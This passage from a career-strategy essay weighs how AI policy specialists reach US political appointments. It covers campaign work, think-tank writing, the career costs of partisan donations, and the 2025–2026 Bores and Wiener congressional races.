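None of the ten came directly from a campaign staff job. At least six had worked in government under an earlier president of the same party. Sacks had raised money for the campaign, and Kratsios had helped lead the transition's technology work. Others may have given less well-known, unpaid advice to a campaign or transition. Commerce briefly chose a former Anthropic researcher to lead the standards center in 2026, which would have added work at an AI company to the routes into these jobs.

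These careers don't settle the dispute between Parsneau and the 2014 study. Estevez and Prabhakar seem to have been appointed for their expertise, while Sacks, a political supporter who had never worked in government, fits Parsneau's view better. Kratsios, Feith and Kessler fit both views, since serving in Trump's first term gave them relevant experience and a record of loyalty.

They also don't show that AI is an exception. Campaign staff were also rare among department heads in Trump's second term and in key policy posts at the Labor Department. Junior AI jobs could be quite different, because campaign work is much more common among Schedule C appointees in general.

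An AI specialist who waits until after the inauguration to make contacts may also find the main senior policy jobs taken. *Presidential Investment in the Administrative State* (2023) found that presidents give policy positions priority over management positions, and make nominations sooner at agencies that carry out their priorities.

### Dean Ball's route

Dean Ball reached a less senior but influential AI post through policy writing. He had worked at two conservative-leaning think tanks, the Manhattan Institute and the Hoover Institution, and later became a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center. He also wrote *Hyperdimensional*, a newsletter on AI policy, and became a prominent critic of a California bill to regulate advanced AI models.

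In April 2025 Ball joined the White House science office as a senior policy adviser on AI, without having worked on Trump's campaign staff. He was the main staff author of the AI Action Plan, the government's main AI strategy, which came out in July. He left in August.

This kind of route is older than AI policy. *Agency control through the appointed hierarchy* (Hollibaugh and Rothenberg, 2023) cites a 1990 study by Ban and Ingraham that described three common types of non-career senior executive. One was the expert who had supported the party while it was out of office and was ready to serve when it won. The others were people with ties to an important constituency or party power base, and people chosen by the president to change an agency's direction.

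Ball's public writing let officials judge his knowledge and politics before they hired him, and it was probably easier to assess than a confidential campaign memo. But his is one successful case, and many people write about AI policy for think tanks without getting an appointment. He had also spent years in conservative policy organizations before AI became his main subject, so starting a newsletter without that background would be much less likely to lead to an appointment.

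### The odds for a campaign worker

The share of appointees who had worked on a campaign is different from the chance that a campaign worker gets an appointment. Suppose 6% of 4,000 appointees, or 240 people, had worked on the winning campaign. If the campaign had 2,400 workers, one in ten of them got a post. If it had 240,000 workers and volunteers, one in a thousand did.

Only 6% of the Labor appointees had been on a transition or inaugural team, but those teams are much smaller than a campaign with all its volunteers, so each member could still have had a good chance of a job.

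The odds of an AI post are lower again, because several things have to go right. Consider someone who joins a candidate before the primaries, with these assumed chances:

- 0.25 that the candidate wins the nomination;
- 0.5 that the nominee wins the election;
- 0.2 that the worker then gets any political post;
- 0.1 that the post involves AI policy.

0.25 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400

For an AI specialist, the last figure might be 0.5, which raises the overall chance to 1 in 80. These numbers are guesses, but they show how much the chance depends on expertise and on when a person joins.

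| Stage | Campaign worker | AI specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Before the primaries | 1 in 400 | 1 in 80 |
| After the candidate wins the nomination | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| After the candidate wins the election | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 |

Joining later looks better in the table because the candidate has already cleared some of the hurdles. But someone who joins late may know fewer of the people who choose appointees, so their chance of getting any post could be below 0.2. A specialist's chance could be above 0.2 if the new administration badly needs AI expertise.

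Campaigning adds less than 1 in 80 to the specialist's chance of an AI appointment, because they might have been appointed anyway. If they would have had a 1 in 100 chance by staying at a think tank, joining the campaign before the primaries would raise their chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 80, an increase of only 1 in 400.

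## What does joining one party's side cost, and whom should that deter?

Working for one party makes it much harder to get an appointment from the other. This matters less to someone who would serve under only one party than to a specialist who wants to work on AI whoever is president, because a partisan record can also hurt the specialist's chances at some think tanks and, lately, in the civil service.

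### Party lock-in

80,000 Hours warns that political work affects a person's public profile for life. Anyone who works for a Republican will find it harder to work for a Democrat later, and vice versa. Some think tanks and congressional offices also care whom an applicant has worked for. 80,000 Hours advises people who may want another kind of policy job to ask someone in that field whether campaign work would be a barrier.

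Joining one party's side sacrifices little chance of an appointment overall, because people without party ties rarely get one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a neutral specialist has a 1% chance of an appointment under either party. Joining a Democratic campaign might raise this to 5% under a Democratic president and cut it to zero under a Republican. If each party is equally likely to win, the overall chance rises from 1% to 2.5%. This suggests that the more serious losses are in jobs outside the appointments system that a neutral person could have held under both parties.

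Political work can also tie someone to one faction of a party. The Trump administration wants loyalty to Trump and dislikes donations to Republicans who have opposed him, according to *Considerations around career costs of political donations*, an October 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. A Republican who works for a losing candidate in the 2028 primaries could face a similar problem if the party's nominee becomes president.

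### Years out of power

The presidency has changed parties at each of the last three elections, so an appointee should expect to spend at least four years out of power at some point. Several of the AI officials appointed since 2021, including Michael Kratsios, Jeffrey Kessler and David Feith, spent their years out of power in business, law or think tanks. These officials all returned to government, and nobody seems to have counted the appointees who didn't.

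Campaign workers can work for party committees, political action committees, advocacy nonprofits or data firms between races. 80,000 Hours says these jobs have better conditions and longer career paths than campaigns do. Few of them are likely to involve much AI policy, though. A job with a member of Congress may be better for AI policy work, since both parties have members in Congress whoever is president.

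### Civil service jobs and fellowships

Civil servants avoid much of this problem because they keep their jobs when the president changes, and the law forbids agencies to hire them for their politics. Non-partisan fellowships typically place people in an agency or congressional office for a year or two, where they can gain experience without campaigning for anyone. A fellow in a congressional office still works for a Democrat or a Republican, so the placement may not look entirely neutral afterward.

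Civil servants rise more slowly because they usually move up through the career grades, and political appointees hold most of the top policy posts. Alan Estevez reached the top export control job only after a long Pentagon career, while some people with campaign ties have got significant posts fairly young.

Civil servants get more time in government than political appointees. If the parties alternate every four years and an appointee serves two years each time their side wins, they spend two of every eight years in office, while a civil servant could work on the same policy for all eight.

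The protection is weaker than it used to be. The October post describes speculation that the Trump administration is illegally checking civil service applicants' donations, although its author doubts this happens systematically. Schedule Policy/Career has also made some policy staff easier to dismiss.

### How much can a donation cost?

The best-documented part of this argument concerns donations to federal candidates, which are public and searchable by name. A donation is a much weaker sign of allegiance than a campaign job, so if a small one can keep someone from getting an appointment, campaign work for the same candidate presumably can too.

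Most of the evidence comes from two forum posts. In *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, DanielFilan (2025) passed on a warning from several people in AI governance. The other, from October, is by someone who works on the technical side, not in policy, but who talked to about seven policy people and had some of them review a draft.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| People have ruled themselves out of AI policy posts with gifts of under $10 | Hearsay from several people in AI governance |
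| A $25 gift to Hillary Clinton years earlier cost someone a fairly important appointment | One secondhand story, with "many other stories that rhyme" |
| Giving more than $10,000 to Democrats makes a civil service job about 20% harder to get | The October author's guess |
| Donations matter little for technical civil service jobs | The word of one trusted person in the federal government |

This evidence doesn't show how often donations matter, because neither post compares similar applicants who had and hadn't donated. Rejected applicants may not know the real reason either. Reviewers told the October author that the bar for the same item was both too high and too low. The author took this as a sign of a fair balance, but it could equally mean that nobody knows where the bar should be.

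The stories are still worth taking seriously for political appointments. The Presidential Personnel Office has few staff and many applicants, and searching donation records is a quick way to shorten the list. People in policy also told the October author that some important posts were hard to fill because the best candidates had all donated to Democrats. The author had heard no similar stories about civil service jobs.

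Nearly all of this concerns the Trump administration. The posts give no example of a Democratic administration rejecting someone over a small donation to a Republican. The next president may care less about donations, or may copy the practice.

A past donation is hard to cancel out. According to the October post, donating to both parties doesn't make a person look neutral. Someone who wants to switch sides would probably need to explain their change of heart convincingly, to have never switched before, and to have donated about five times as much to the new party as to the old one. These too are the author's impressions.

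For some people, donating to a party has little additional downside. tlevin, a commenter on DanielFilan's post, listed people who have already donated to the same party, those who have publicly criticized the other party at length, and those who would be unwilling to work for it.

### Who should abstain?

The October post recommends that people who are seriously considering a policy career and are open to serving under a Republican normally give nothing to either party. People who could work with only one party can give to that party. Most others take a test of how well they would fit into a Republican administration. The post recommends that those who score 11 or more not give to Democrats and think hard about joining the Trump administration now.

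The test has more than 30 items. Some of the main ones are:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Has a security clearance | +4 |
| Would work in the Trump administration, despite a large pay cut and less job security | +3 |
| Is very senior, such as the head of an organization | +3 |
| Is a Republican at heart | +2 |
| Could get excited about Trump's agenda | +2 |
| Has given to Democrats or a prominent anti-Trump Republican | −1 |
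| Has given to Clinton, Biden or Harris | −2 |
| Has obvious public ties to EA or AI safety | −1 |

A researcher with a clearance who would work for Trump starts with 7 points. Being a US citizen, being at least 30, working well with people of all political views, and reliably producing good work each add one point. That makes 11, so they should not donate to Democrats. If they also have public ties to AI safety and work at an organization known for it, their score drops to 9 and they can donate.

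Past gifts to Democrats lower the score, which makes further gifts easier to justify. That makes sense if the earlier gifts have already done most of the damage.

The author chose the weights by judgment and admits that adding them up is "kind of silly", since some of the factors multiply. Nobody has checked the scores against who gets hired. The author deliberately set the threshold high, finding it hard to imagine the government urgently needing more than 40 such people (an estimated 5% or so of those qualified) while still being picky about their politics. On this view, most technical researchers give up very little by donating.

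### The case for donating anyway

If everyone who understood AI safety avoided donating to protect their careers, the politicians who champion it would have less support against well-funded opponents. The October author proposes that the few people best suited to government not donate, while the rest do. Donors could also each give to only one party. Champions of AI safety in both parties would then get money, and each donor would remain eligible for one party's appointments, though they might have to pass over a better candidate in the other party.

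Zach Stein-Perlman, who reposted *Considerations around career costs of political donations* on the EA Forum, thought the direct effects of large donations strongly outweigh the personal downsides for almost everyone. He made an exception for people who might really work in a Republican administration and don't already give to Democrats. He also suggested that people planning to give Democrats less than $1,000 consider giving nothing or more than that, because a small donation goes on the public record like a large one but helps the candidate much less.

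One LessWrong commenter argued that weighing the career risks and then not donating to a Democrat one likes seemed typical of Democrats, and that some people on the right would find it more off-putting than the donation. Another commenter replied that Republican staffers are just as strategic about their careers. The first accepted that many of them avoid such donations, and wasn't confident that the effect was real or large. This is a weak reason to donate, because personnel staff can look up a donation but can't see a decision not to make one. It is a better reason for applicants to learn how conservatives think and talk.

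Marcus Abramovitch went further in a comment on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025), writing that "nobody cares" and that people don't look donations up. He pointed out that JD Vance had insulted Trump repeatedly before becoming vice president. But Vance was already a well-known politician, while a screener may spend only a few minutes on a junior applicant. Another commenter had heard from people in government that the administration was checking donations, and Abramovitch softened his claim slightly.

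### The Bores and Wiener campaigns

The cost of joining one party's side became a practical question in October 2025, when two Democratic state legislators were running for Congress. Alex Bores of New York had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires safety plans from developers of the largest AI models. Scott Wiener of California had written SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed.

Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, asked readers to give up to $7,000, the legal maximum, but told them to consider their careers first. The post includes a calculation with two unknowns:

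- p is the chance that the donor will one day want a federal job;
- r is the value of having the donor in government, as a share of the value of having Bores in Congress.

Neyman guessed that there was a 50% chance of an administration that discriminates by donation, and a 20% chance that it would then turn away a technical researcher who would otherwise have been hired. Together that is 10%, so the career cost is 0.1 × p × r. On the other side, Neyman estimated that giving the maximum to Bores and to similar candidates later would do as much good as raising Bores' chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points, or 0.002. Donating is worthwhile when:

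0.1 × p × r < 0.002, or p × r < 2%

For a technical researcher with a p of 10% and an r of 3%, p × r is 0.3%, well under the 2% limit. Neyman's estimate of the risk of rejection is twice as high for governance researchers, which halves their limit to 1%. They are also more likely to want a federal job. With a p of 40% and the same r, p × r would be 1.2%, just over their limit.

Neyman thought an ordinary safety researcher at an AI company should probably donate. A junior researcher at a non-partisan think tank who might want a federal job within a few years probably shouldn't, unless they would find it hard to work under Trump anyway. Neyman considered the head of an important safety team a borderline case. This advice rests on guesses that Neyman was very unsure of, but for the ordinary technical researcher, the estimated harm to their career could be several times greater without changing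 the answer.

Neyman's second appeal, *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener*, also warned federal lobbyists that they might want to wait until Nancy Pelosi, who then held the seat, had retired before donating. Giving earlier risked offending a powerful Democrat. Pelosi later endorsed Wiener's opponent, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

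Anthropic employees gave $186,000 to Bores and more than $110,000 to Wiener, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Outside groups spent far more on the Bores race. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that a group funded by OpenAI's president and other technology investors had spent $7.6 million against Bores, while groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him.

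Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026. With 87% of ballots counted, Micah Lasher led him by 39.1% to 35%, a gap of 4,284 votes (Strauss, 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*). Wiener won in November against Connie Chan, who conceded the day after the election, trailing by 44.5% to 55.5% (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*).

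One win and one loss are too few to judge whether donating was wise. Neyman had given Bores only a 20% chance of winning, so a loss was the most likely result. The margin does show why it could matter if many people choose not to donate. Neyman had guessed that each extra vote would cost $300. At that rate, closing the gap would have cost about $1.3 million, or the maximum primary donation of $3,500 from about 370 more people. The real cost was probably higher, because voters had already seen so much advertising in the race.

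It is too early to know what the donors have lost. Many may never apply for a government job, and those who do may not find out whether the donation counted against them.

### Ties to EA and AI safety

The October post suggests that public ties to EA or AI safety might be a bigger barrier to government work than party affiliation, and that this was also true under Biden, but it gives no cases. The test deducts up to three points for such ties and half a point for having registered as a Democrat, but up to five points for donations.

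If the claim is right, someone who has spent years at a well-known AI safety organization gains less by staying neutral, because an administration may already be wary of their employer. Campaign work might help them by giving the party a reason to trust them that has nothing to do with AI. It is less likely to help if the administration objects to their views on AI and not just to their associates.

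Commerce picked a former Anthropic researcher to lead CAISI, then changed its mind. This could be an example of this cost, but the department may have had other reasons. Running CAISI is the kind of job the October author had in mind for senior technical people. CAISI still had no permanent leader in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

### Shifting loyalties

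Campaign work can also change what a person wants. 80,000 Hours warns that people who spend a long time in a political coalition tend to adopt its priorities. As they make friends and win promotions, they find it harder to ask whether they should work with the other party or leave politics. An AI specialist who joins a campaign to improve its AI policy might end up defending whatever policy it has.

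80,000 Hours suggests that people who are less ideological and somewhat wary of politics may be less prone to this. They may keep their own priorities but lose appointments to more committed candidates. Personnel staff look for loyalty, and the October post's test gives two points for real enthusiasm about Trump's agenda.

Neither source has data on how often people's loyalties shift. The risk is probably lower for an outside adviser who keeps a job at a university or think tank than for full-time campaign staff, whose next job may depend on the party.

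### Is 2029 too late?

If the government makes its most important decisions about AI before January 2029, the next president's appointees will have missed them.

80,000 Hours argues that electoral work suits people who expect AI to transform the world soon, because elections happen on fixed dates and newcomers can start within months and see results within a year or two. It also expects AI to be slow to replace campaign advisers, since so much of their work is varied and face to face.

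This is a good argument for helping a candidate win, but a weaker one for seeking an appointment, which comes only after the election, the vetting and often a long wait. The argument was also stronger before the 2026 midterms. The next regular federal elections are in November 2028. Someone who joins a presidential campaign in 2027 could help write its AI policy fairly soon, but the candidate couldn't carry it out until 2029. A job with a member of Congress such as Wiener, who takes office in January 2027, would offer some influence two years earlier.

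A crisis could also change the hiring rules. The October author thinks that if the government took over the AI companies or started a national AI project, it might hire people whose political records would rule them out today, as it hired Robert Oppenheimer for the Manhattan Project despite his Communist ties. Anyone who had stayed out of politics to keep their options open would then have gained little. But the government might not relax its standards, and Neyman doubts that one more researcher could do much to steer such a large project.
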